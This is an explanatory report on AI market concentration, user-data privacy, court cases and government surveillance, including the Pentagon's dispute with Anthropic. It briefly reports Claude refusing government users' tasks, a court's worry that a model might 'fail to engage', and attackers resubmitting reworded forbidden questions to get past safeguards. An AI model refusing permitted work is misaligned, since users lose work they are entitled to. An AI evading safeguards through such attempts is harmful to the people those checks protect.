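Access to a model's weights is not enough for some research. Researchers who want to know what a model learned from particular documents also need its training data, and none of the 16 prominent open releases that Mozilla examined came with full details of that data. Researchers need hardware too, and few groups could run a model as large as Kimi K3. To help, India offers companies and researchers more than 38,000 chips at about 65 rupees an hour, roughly 40% below market rates, according to Shrivastava. A Swiss public consortium went further by training its own model on public supercomputers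 and publishing the weights, data and code.

### What builders get in return

Customers accept these risks because renting a model is cheap. Mozilla estimates that a million tokens from a model as capable as GPT-4 cost about $20 three years ago and about $0.40 in 2026. If the insurance company handled 100,000 claims a year at 5,000 tokens each, its annual bill would have fallen from $10,000 to $200, while training its own model would cost far more.

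A rented model can also do work that a small firm would once have hired people to do. An OECD paper on generative AI and competition cites field experiments in which AI raised productivity most for less experienced workers. Smaller teams may therefore be able to enter businesses that used to need large, skilled staffs. So a few suppliers can support a more competitive market among their customers, as long as the suppliers don't take over that market.

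Customers also get support. In a survey commissioned by Mozilla, software developers reported that 63% of organisations adopting closed models had put them into everyday use, compared with 51% for open ones. Projects with help from an established supplier reached that stage 67% of the time, compared with 33% for those built entirely in-house. The supplier may not explain the difference, because companies may keep their hardest or most sensitive projects in-house. Cheap access doesn't guarantee a profit, since only 5% of businesses' AI pilots, open or closed, produced a measurable financial benefit.

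### Are open-weight models a way out?

A customer with a copy of the weights can't lose the model because of a price rise, a change in terms or a letter from the US government. The insurance company would not need its own chips, because many firms rent out access to the same open-weight model. In 2025, customers on the OpenRouter marketplace could get DeepSeek V3 from 16 companies but GPT-5 from only two, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025). When DeepSeek raised one of its output prices at least 2.3-fold in August 2026, customers could look for another host, which they can't do when the developer has the only copy of a model.

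Mozilla's most quoted figures suggest that many people already use open models. Its first report, published in July 2026, put them at about a third of AI use and about 4% of revenue. But the two figures cover different periods. The usage figure is open models' share of tokens on OpenRouter in late 2025. The revenue figure comes from Nagle and Yue, who studied OpenRouter from May to September 2025, when open models averaged only 20.67% of tokens.

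Nagle and Yue could not see what customers paid, so they multiplied each model's tokens by the lowest price any provider listed for it. By this estimate, open models earned 4.18% of revenue. OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market, and its users are probably more eager to try new models than most businesses are. But nobody could count the open models that people run on their own machines, which produce no revenue.

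By Nagle and Yue's figures, open models' tokens cost about a sixth as much as closed models' tokens. Open models had 20.67% of token use and 4.18% of revenue, or 0.20 points of revenue per point of use. Closed models had 79.33% of use and 95.82% of revenue, or 1.21 points of revenue per point of use. The same calculation with Mozilla's pair of figures gives about a twelfth, which exaggerates how cheap open models are because the pair mixes periods.

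| Source | Period | Open share of tokens | Open share of revenue or spending | Price relative to closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | Late 2025 for tokens, mid-2025 for revenue | About a third | About 4% | About a twelfth |
| Nagle and Yue | May to September 2025 | 20.67% | 4.18% | About a sixth |
| Vercel | June 2026 | 29% | Just under 4% | About a tenth |
| Vercel | July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% | About a sixth |

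Vercel's figures cover a different group of customers and include only four Chinese developers serving their own models, so they probably understate the open share. They also value every request at list price. Even so, they suggest that Mozilla's two figures were roughly accurate by June 2026 but out of date a month later, when customers began paying more for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Both models cost over eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's, and buyers used them for agent work that closed models had previously done.

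Open models do a lot of work for coding tools and agents, which process far more text than a person chatting does, so their share of tokens can differ from their share of users or tasks. Their share of revenue can also be small even when the benefit is large, because customers keep the savings from low prices. Nagle and Yue estimate that businesses could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by replacing closed models with open ones that were cheaper and scored at least as well.

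That estimate is probably too high. It assumes that test scores capture everything a customer cares about, although open models do worse on tests whose questions are private, and it extrapolates from less than 1% of the market. Customers may also have good reasons to pay more for closed models. Nagle, who is also an adviser to the Linux Foundation, suggests in *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (2025) that they stay because of switching costs, trust in familiar names and contracts that offer legal assurances.

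Businesses can use both open and closed models. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), an investor predicts that open models will eventually handle 95% of companies' requests and leave the hardest 5% to OpenAI or Anthropic. Krikorian advises developers to keep an open model tested and ready even if they normally use a closed one. For the insurance company, an open model a few months behind the frontier would probably be a good enough backup. But a team that relied on Mythos 5 to find flaws no other model could find had no such backup in June.

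The small share of revenue could matter more in the long run. A company can keep using the weights it has downloaded, but somebody has to pay for the next model. Meta can pay from its advertising income, though its temporary switch to a closed flagship model in 2026 suggests that its open releases may not last. Mozilla links the Chinese releases partly to industrial policy, since free weights make developers around the world dependent on Chinese models while users supply the chips. If Beijing or the companies ended these releases, existing models would still work but would fall further behind each new closed model.

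## What do AI companies learn about their users, and who else can get it?

A company that runs an AI model for its customers receives everything they send to the model. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and businesses send them contracts and computer code. The company can use these records to catch misuse or to train its next model. Courts, police and thieves may also obtain whatever the company has kept, as may a buyer if it goes bankrupt.

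### What happens to a prompt?

Suppose a nurse pastes a patient's letter into a personal ChatGPT account and asks for a summary. The nurse's computer encrypts the letter so that nobody can read it on the way to OpenAI. OpenAI's computers then decrypt it, because the model can't work on encrypted text. OpenAI stores the letter and the summary in the nurse's chat history.

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may also train later models on the letter, unless the nurse has opted out or used a temporary chat. It first tries to reduce the personal information in the training data.

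AI companies also run software that checks conversations for signs of misuse, and they may keep whatever it flags for much longer. Anthropic may keep flagged chats for up to two years and the software's scores for them for up to seven years, according to its *How long do you store my data?*

People read some chats too, often just to judge how good the answers were. OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to do this, according to The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, a Russian account of an investigation by the news site 404 Media. The contractors see whole conversations but not users' names. OpenAI first runs the conversations through a program called Privacy Filter to remove personal details, but admits that it misses some. Even if the program removed the patient's name from the nurse's letter, the patient's job, village and rare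 illness might be enough to identify them.

One reviewer thought users probably had no idea that a contractor might read their chats. That could be a legal problem in Europe, because the EU's top court ruled in 2025 that the company collecting the data must tell users (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). In the US, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action on 16 September 2026, accusing OpenAI of misleading them about privacy while "strangers" at other companies reviewed millions of conversations (Konnath, 2026, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*).

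Anthropic and Google also use human reviewers. Anthropic told 404 Media that, to improve its models, reviewers read only the chats of people who have switched on a setting that allows it. Google warns users in its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* not to enter anything confidential that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Turning off a setting called Keep Activity stops reviews meant to improve the product, but not reviews for safety.

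If the nurse deletes the chat, it disappears from the history immediately, and OpenAI removes it from its systems within 30 days unless the company has a legal or security reason to keep it. But deleting a chat doesn't undo training that has already used it. Anthropic tells its users that deleted chats won't be used in future training, but that models already trained on them won't be changed.

AI companies can learn about users from more than the text of their chats. On phones, Google may collect contacts, call and message logs, installed apps, screen contents and the user's general location. Gemini can also draw on the user's Search and YouTube history. Google says it doesn't use Gemini chats to choose advertisements and promises to tell users if that changes.

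### Do business customers get better terms?

If the clinic sent the letter through OpenAI's API instead, OpenAI would not train on it unless the clinic opted in. OpenAI would normally keep the letter for up to 30 days in a log for investigating misuse. Anthropic also deletes most API data within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?*.

| Account | Usual storage | What the company may keep longer |
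|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Chats it needs for legal or security reasons |
| Claude, personal | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Training copies for up to 5 years, if the user allows training; flagged chats for up to 2 years |
| Gemini, personal | 18 months, unless the user changes it; 72 hours with Keep Activity off | Chats that a person has reviewed, for up to 3 years |
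| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Files and conversations that the customer stores through certain features |
| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | Flagged requests for up to 2 years |

Default settings matter because many people never change them. If a nurse puts a letter into Gemini without changing the settings, Google keeps it for 18 months. If a human reviewer has read the letter, deleting it doesn't remove the reviewer's copy, which Google has disconnected from the nurse's account.

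Some business customers can get a stricter arrangement called zero data retention, in which the provider doesn't store prompts or answers after the model replies. But on 9 June 2026, the day it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic stopped offering this for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires 30 days of storage for these models, even when customers use them through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud.

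Anthropic says it stores users' text because some attacks show up only across many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question, hoping one gets through, and each might look harmless by itself. By default, no Anthropic staff can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can open it in certain cases, such as when software flags it, and a log they can't alter records each access.

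OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, after telling them in writing. So as models become more dangerous, even customers with the strongest privacy terms may have to accept more monitoring.

### Courts

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for training its models on their work without permission. In May 2025 they persuaded the court to order OpenAI to preserve chats it would normally have deleted, in case these contained evidence.

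The order covered most personal ChatGPT plans, the Team plan and ordinary API customers, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It didn't cover the Enterprise and Edu plans or API customers with zero retention. If someone deleted a personal chat that June, it disappeared from their screen, but OpenAI kept a copy. The company stored these copies separately and let only a small legal and security team open them.

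OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025. A month later the company still held some chats from April to September, though not those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or Britain.

The publishers also wanted to read chats. They first asked for 120 million but accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, according to *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026). In October 2025, OpenAI proposed instead to search that sample and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' work. It compared giving up whole conversations to letting somebody listen to an entire private discussion rather than a five-second clip.

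In November Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected the narrower plan, ruling that even unrelated chats could matter because they might show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with the publishers' products. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld that ruling on 5 January 2026. He accepted that users had "sincere" privacy interests but thought these were protected well enough because the sample was a small part of the logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and an existing court order limited what the publishers could do with evidence.

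In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting chats, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. OpenAI denied violating the preservation order, Moreno (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*. The court had not ruled on the main copyright question by early November, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

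The case shows how much a company's promise to delete chats depends on the courts. None of the people who wrote the 20 million chats was a party to the lawsuit. Customers whose records OpenAI had never stored were not affected.

### Police and the third-party doctrine

Police can ask an AI company for a particular person's chats, or ask who wrote a particular chat. In October 2025, a US warrant ordering OpenAI to identify a ChatGPT user became public, the first known to do so. The suspected administrator of a child-abuse site had told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and shared some prompts, and investigators wanted to know whose account they came from. Because they got a warrant, the case didn't test whether they needed one.

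The US Constitution normally requires police to get a warrant before they search somebody's home or phone. Under the third-party doctrine, it often doesn't require one for records a person gave to a business. The Supreme Court applied this doctrine to bank records in 1976 and to dialled telephone numbers in 1979, reasoning that people who share information with a company accept the risk that the company will pass it on.

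In 2018, in Carpenter v. United States, the court refused to extend the rule to long-term records of a mobile phone's location. It reasoned that such records reveal a great deal about a person's life and that people can hardly avoid creating them, because modern life requires a phone. Police now generally need a warrant to get them.

None of these rulings concerned chatbots. The older cases would favour the police, since people choose what they type into ChatGPT, but the 2018 case would favour the user, since years of chats can reveal more than a bank statement or a map of somebody's movements. A federal appeals court decided in 2010 that police need a warrant for email stored by a provider, but chatbots differ from email because the user is writing to the provider's own machine rather than to another person. A 1986 law protects the contents of many stored messages, but lawyers disagree about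 whether it covers chatbot conversations.

Judge Stein's ruling hints at how a court might apply the third-party doctrine to chatbots. OpenAI had compared its users to people whose calls were wiretapped, and he replied that the users "voluntarily submitted their communications". He also noted that OpenAI legally owns the logs, according to *Un juge fédéral de New York a confirmé une ordonnance* (2026). But he was deciding what publishers could see in a civil lawsuit, with names removed, not whether police can read a named person's chats without a warrant.

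### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, some of which play a friend, a romantic partner or a therapist. Its investors once valued it at more than $1 billion. When it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*.

The draft contract for the sale of Character.AI listed account details, chat contents, advertising data and training datasets among the assets, according to Exame's *Character.AI tem leilão marcado e oferta inclui chats* (2026). More than 21 million US accounts were involved, and the owners of more than 2.1 million of them had given an age under 18. Some users had told the characters about self-harm, eating disorders or thoughts of suicide.

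IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* reported that the company's privacy policy had said "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". Attorneys general from 42 states objected to the sale, arguing that the contract didn't require the buyer to keep Character.AI's privacy promises or honour users' deletion requests, and that the buyer could resell the data without telling anybody.

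They also objected that the buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, was a day old when Character.AI chose it as the first bidder and hadn't said who owned it. The buyer later named the venture fund Octave as its backer. The US Trustee, who supervises bankruptcies for the Justice Department, then dropped an objection to the buyer's role as first bidder.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid worth about $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. That is about $1.50 for each US account, though the price also covers the brand, the apps, the AI models and the accounts of users in other countries. Disney agreed to pay $20 million to license some of the technology, but not user data.

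Character.AI said it was selling a working service, not "user data to a data buyer", and that the chats had to move for users to keep their accounts. It excluded all accounts of users under 18, according to Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*. This exclusion answers part of the states' complaint, but the data may still include children who gave a false age. A Delaware judge was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, according to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026).

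The contract also excludes data that the company already had to erase by law after a valid request, so an adult's best protection was to ask for deletion before the sale closed. That is difficult for people who have forgotten their account, and impossible for a relative or friend whom a user described to a chatbot.

Many privacy policies make an exception for bankruptcy, Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, said in Cotidianul's *Falimentul startup-urilor de inteligență artificială expune datele confidențiale ale utilizatorilor*. Courts and regulators can still win better terms for users. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt, its co-founder Anne Wojcicki and a research institute bid $305 million for its customers' DNA data and accepted new limits on its use, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Co-Founder, Former CEO Wins Auction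 for Genetic Data* (2025).

### Breaches

In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found that anyone on the internet could open a database belonging to the Chinese developer DeepSeek without a password. The database held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys to the company's systems. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported the problem, but outsiders can't tell whether anyone else had already copied the contents.

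Some ChatGPT users' chats became public without a break-in. The users had created links to share a chat with particular people, and those chats turned up in Google's search results. Many of the users probably didn't expect strangers to find them. OpenAI then withdrew the feature, according to The Insider.

A breach also costs the company that suffers it. IBM put the average cost of a US breach in 2025 at $10.22 million, including investigation, legal work and lost business, according to Inc. Russia (2026). A breach at a leading AI company would probably cost much more. But the company doesn't pay for all the harm to its users, so it has less reason to prevent breaches than they would like.

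### What does concentration add?

Suppose 100 million people use AI chatbots, and every company has a 2% chance of a complete breach each year. If one firm holds all the records, the expected loss is 2 million records a year. If ten firms hold 10 million records each, the expected loss is 200,000 per firm, again 2 million in total.

The single firm would lose all its data about once in 50 years. With ten firms whose breaches are unrelated, at least one would have a breach in about 18% of years, usually exposing 10 million people. The single firm's breach could be harder to cope with, because everybody would need new passwords and help with fraud in the same month.

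The single firm's records would also be more complete. Suppose someone uses AI for health questions, personal finance and work. If one firm handles all three, a thief could learn that this person is ill, in debt and responsible for a company's payments, which is enough to write a very convincing fraudulent message. If three firms each handle one, a single breach reveals only one of these facts. But the chance of at least one breach in a given year is about 5.9% across the three firms, compared with 2% for the single firm. Splitting the records therefore makes a partial leak more likely but a complete one much less likely.

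But large and small firms are unlikely to have equal breach rates. A large firm can pay for better security, and if that halved its rate to 1%, its expected loss would fall to 1 million records a year. It is also a more attractive target, and if that doubled its rate to 4%, its expected loss would rise to 4 million. There have been too few serious breaches at AI companies to show which effect is stronger.

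A legal order to one AI company can cover a very large number of people. The publishers had to win against only OpenAI to have the deleted chats of most personal ChatGPT users preserved. If those users had been spread over ten firms, the publishers would have needed a claim against each. Governments that want to use AI companies' records to watch a population also need to go to fewer companies when users are concentrated in a few firms.

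A large company can also afford to resist demands for its users' data, where a small firm might give in sooner. OpenAI spent months contesting the publishers' demands. It lost the dispute over the sample, but the publishers got 20 million chats, with identifying details removed, instead of the 120 million they first wanted.

Small firms are also more likely to fail, so the sale of Character.AI is better evidence against a market of many weak companies than against concentration. But a wave of bankruptcies could increase concentration, because large companies can buy the failed ones' assets. In August 2026 Google won an auction for data from the bankrupt airline Spirit, according to PPC Land (2026). It bought about 100 million emails and 500 million workplace messages for $10 million. Inc. Russia reports that Google plans to use the data to develop products and train AI. The court approved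 the sale after Google agreed to exclude passengers' personal information and sensitive details about employees.

Concentration may also weaken users' bargaining position. A company that wants a Mythos-class model has to accept 30 days of storage, and few other suppliers have a model as good. Customers who care about storage still have some choice, because privacy terms vary among the leading firms. Google has a 72-hour option, while OpenAI and Anthropic usually store data for 30 days.

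### Ways to keep prompts private

The clinic could avoid these risks from AI companies by running an open-weight model on its own machine, because no AI company would then receive the letters. The best model that fits on one chip is much less capable than frontier models, but it is probably good enough to sort letters by urgency. The clinic would be responsible for security, though, and a small clinic may be worse at it than OpenAI. A court could still order the clinic to hand over its records.

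If the clinic rents an open-weight model from a hosting company, the host still receives the letters, but the clinic could move to another host if the privacy terms got worse.

With zero retention, the clinic could still use the best closed models, except those for which the provider requires storage. It also protects data from courts, as it did under the preservation order, when there was nothing stored to preserve. But the clinic would need OpenAI's approval, and some features, such as stored files and agents, don't qualify. Whatever the agreement, OpenAI keeps images that software flags as possible child sexual abuse so that a person can review them. The provider's computers also have to process every letter to answer, and the clinic can't check for itself that they store nothing.

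Special hardware could reduce the need to trust the operator. In confidential computing, a chip decrypts data only inside a protected part of its memory, which the owner of the computer can't normally read. The chip also uses a secret key, built in by its maker, to sign a statement identifying the software it is running. The clinic's computer checks the statement and sends the letter only if the software is a version known not to keep copies. The text then stays encrypted on the operator's machines except inside the protected memory. In 2024, Apple announced a cloud service of this kind for its AI features.

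This protection has limits. The clinic has to trust the chip's maker, and researchers have repeatedly bypassed such protections, usually when they had physical access to the machine. Somebody also has to check that the approved software discards the letter. If the operator can see nothing, it can't look for attacks spread over many requests, which is why Anthropic stores prompts for its most capable models.

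OpenAI offers some customers a compromise called Private Safety Processing. In one version, the company stores prompts in encrypted logs, which software checks for misuse and people don't read unless the law requires it. That exception implies that OpenAI can decrypt the logs, so a court might be able to order it to hand them over.

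## Does concentration make government surveillance easier?

A government that wants to watch people may ask an AI company for its users' records, or ask to use the company's model on information the government already holds. When only a few companies lead, the records are easier to get, because officials have to compel or persuade only two or three companies. But the model may be harder to get, because officials have few other sellers if those companies refuse.

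Suppose each company has a 50% chance of cooperating and decides independently. Officials who want everybody's records need all the companies to agree, while officials who want a model need only one:

| Number of companies | Chance that all hand over their records | Chance that at least one supplies a model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Companies don't decide independently whether to help with government surveillance. A law can compel all of them at once, and each can see what happened to the last company that refused. In 2026 the US Defense Department punished Anthropic as a warning to others.

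### What the Pentagon asked for

Most of what is public about the negotiations comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out the facts that neither side disputed. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic signed a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. The agreement let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision.

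In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance of Americans. Amodei, its chief executive, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

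American agencies can lawfully buy some personal data, such as phone location records, from commercial brokers. If an agency bought the records of a million people and an analyst needed an hour to study each person, the work would keep about 500 analysts busy for a year. A model reading 100,000 tokens about each person would cost $40,000 in total at $0.40 per million tokens, Mozilla's estimate of the 2026 price for a model as capable as GPT-4. Buying the data is legal whether people or a model analyze it, so a contract for all lawful uses would probably permit the model's analysis. The shortage of analysts used to limit such work, so no legal limit was needed.

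The Pentagon objected to a private company setting the limits. Unlike Anthropic's managers, elected officials answer to voters and courts. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had suggested that officials could phone the company for an exception, which he thought would give it a role in military decisions. Disagreement over what a limit covers could also cause trouble during an operation.

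On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said his many other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise, he said, he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or force it to supply Claude without limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

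### The penalty and the courts

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies began ending their use of Claude within days.

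Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic would have hurt the company more than losing government sales. Anthropic rents its computers from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell to the military. Taken literally, the ban would have made them choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. When a few large suppliers serve the whole industry, a government can threaten a model developer through the companies that rent it computers.

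The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. It won in San Francisco on 27 August, when the judge ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process, and that Hegseth had no power to order a general boycott. The evidence against the company was thin. The whole justification was in a four-page memo by Michael, whose main claim was that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. The government later gave up most of that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, to say that the two sides were "very close".

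The ruling didn't end the Pentagon's ban. Michael said afterwards that Anthropic was still a designated risk for the department and its contractors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. The designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, was still before the federal appeals court in Washington.

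The DC Circuit upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk by two votes to one on 25 September. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority pointed to cases where Claude had refused government users' tasks, and to a dispute over whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas operation. Because Anthropic could train its restrictions into the model, the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system might "fail to engage". It also found that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of its chief executive's public statements.

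The two courts disagreed partly because the laws they applied are worded differently. The law that the San Francisco judge applied covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system. The law in the Washington case also covers a supplier that might "otherwise manipulate" one, which the majority decided requires no malicious intent. The courts also interpreted the same events differently. The refusals involved an ordinary commercial version of Claude that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. The San Francisco judge saw nothing sinister in that, while the Washington majority treated it as evidence of risk.

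The dispute is still in court. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects a rehearing because the court has overturned decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

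### Did a rival make the refusal less effective?

After Anthropic's refusal, the Pentagon could still get AI from other companies. OpenAI announced its own deal hours after the Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic. By September, officials expected to move all their classified AI work to other suppliers within weeks (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Winning in court might protect Anthropic from punishment for refusing, but it can't stop the Pentagon from turning to competitors, since Anthropic accepts that the Pentagon may buy from whomever it likes.

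OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts rule out some of the same uses. Its July statement of principles lists mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But in January Hegseth had ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, and it is unclear how that clause and OpenAI's limits apply together. If OpenAI's limit on surveillance covers only what is already illegal, it prohibits nothing that the clause would allow. If it also covers lawful analysis of purchased data, OpenAI got a term much like the one for which the government punished Anthropic.

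Two executives' statements give reason to doubt the stronger reading. Amodei told his staff that the safety measures OpenAI had agreed to were "safety theater", though he was describing a competitor on the day he lost the customer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that they "don't get to weigh in" on whether particular military operations were good or bad, according to a CNBC report that Techdirt quotes. Altman could hold that view and still insist on written limits, but it suggests that OpenAI would leave disputes about what those limits mean to the government.

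Anthropic's limit was also weaker than it appeared in the dispute. The Pentagon ran copies of Claude on systems that Anthropic could not enter, so the company could not see the military's prompts and would not have known if somebody had broken the terms. It also could not switch the model off. A model trained to refuse would enforce a limit without anybody watching, but the Washington majority treated Anthropic's ability to train Claude that way as the security risk.

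A company has more bargaining power when no competitor sells an equivalent product. In April, while its ban on Anthropic was still in dispute, the government was discussing how to use Mythos, the company's new model for finding software flaws. According to news reports cited by the San Francisco judge, the National Security Agency, the main US electronic spying agency, had begun deploying it. By December, approved public-sector security teams could use Mythos 5.2 on Amazon's government cloud, including for data covered by US arms-export rules, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). The Pentagon could replace Claude for general work within about seven months, but in April no other company sold a model that matched Mythos's hacking ability.

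This supports the argument that a few companies can act as a check, but only for work that weaker models can't do, and they can sort location records. If Anthropic had been the only company able to do what Hegseth wanted, he would have had to accept its terms or try to force it to supply the model, which would have given him more reason to use the Defense Production Act. Because Anthropic had rivals, he could punish it for refusing.

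Anthropic could also afford to refuse. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most about $50 million every six months, or 0.3% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026. According to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the Washington court in April noted Amodei's statement that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected, and some evidence that the publicity had attracted users. Claude had risen to second place in the app store. Anthropic feared losing far more, possibly billions of dollars, through cancelled private contracts, but a small company that depended on defence work could hardly have taken the risk.

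Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented from the Washington ruling, warned that contractors must now accept the defence secretary's demands or risk being treated as a national security threat. Lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), ask whether the same reasoning would cover a cloud company that threatens to cut off service over unpaid bills. Companies may also have to find, report and remove any Anthropic products they use in Pentagon work. If the ruling stands, officials will find it easier to persuade the few leading companies than they did in 2025.

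### States with their own models

Neither argument applies to a government that doesn't need a company's consent. Amodei most fears an authoritarian state with its own secret frontier model, and in Anthropic's July essay on open models he imagined China's Ministry of State Security using one for surveillance and repression. American companies couldn't prevent this by refusing to help, whether there were many of them or few.

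His remedy of keeping powerful chips out of China could limit surveillance there, because surveillance may depend more on the number of chips than on the quality of the model. Having a model read 10,000 tokens (roughly 7,500 words) a day about each of China's 1.4 billion people would cost about $5.6 million a day, or $2 billion a year, at $0.40 per million tokens. A large state could pay that, but it would need a lot of chips that its companies and army also want. Chip controls might therefore limit how many people it could watch this closely, though probably not its ability to watch a few million dissidents.

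A government can also download an open-weight model. In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Jared Grogan argues that open weights give a government more control than any contract, because no vendor can withdraw them, change their terms or end the service by going bankrupt. The Pentagon was already close to this position with Claude because it had copies that Anthropic couldn't alter, but it still depended on the contract's terms and on Anthropic to train each new version. Open weights would remove the contract, though a government would still need somebody to publish the next model.

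Public evidence of governments using openly released models for surveillance is patchy, and much of it comes from China. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's army had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama into a tool for gathering and processing intelligence. Another Chinese paper described using Llama to help police analyse data. Meta's terms prohibited military use and espionage, but nobody could enforce them on a downloaded copy. The papers don't show that an army or police force used the tools. In February 2025 OpenAI said it had closed accounts that were using ChatGPT to debug software for monitoring protests on Western social media. The software seemed to run on a Llama model, and its makers had apparently planned to send its reports to Chinese security services. OpenAI had an interest in drawing attention to a rival's open model, but it could see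 the users' prompts.

The models in these cases were well behind the frontier, which supports the view that ordinary surveillance doesn't need the best AI. It also weakens the claim that limiting frontier AI to a few careful firms would prevent such surveillance.

Open models can protect people from governments too. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, argues that open research makes it less likely that one company or nation will dominate AI and use it against ordinary people. *Open vs. Closed* (Stanley, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek's R1, which avoided subjects that China's government censors, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. The American company Perplexity retrained the model to remove the censorship, which nobody outside the developer could have done with a closed model. Stanley cautions that such retraining may not remove all the censorship.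 A government can use an open model without the developer's permission, but so can its critics, and the government can't easily monitor or censor the model they use.

### Watching chips and customers

Restricting who may have capable AI requires knowing who is using it. Howard feared that this would lead to surveillance of ordinary computers. He wrote that in 2023 gaming machines held more of the world's computing power than AI systems did, and that both used the same kind of chip. A government that required chips to report on their owners would also have to apply the rule to every chipmaker, or people avoiding monitoring would buy from an exempt one.

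As of December 2026, monitoring under American controls covered far fewer people than that. The controls applied mainly to large data centres and to customers who wanted the strongest models.

The US Commerce Department's rule on overseas data centres took effect on 19 November. It covers certain centres that rent out large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China and other restricted places, according to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. Some operators already providing such services must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, and officials will decide case by case. To comply, an operator must find out where a customer is headquartered and how much computing it rents, but doesn't have to report what an individual types into a chatbot.

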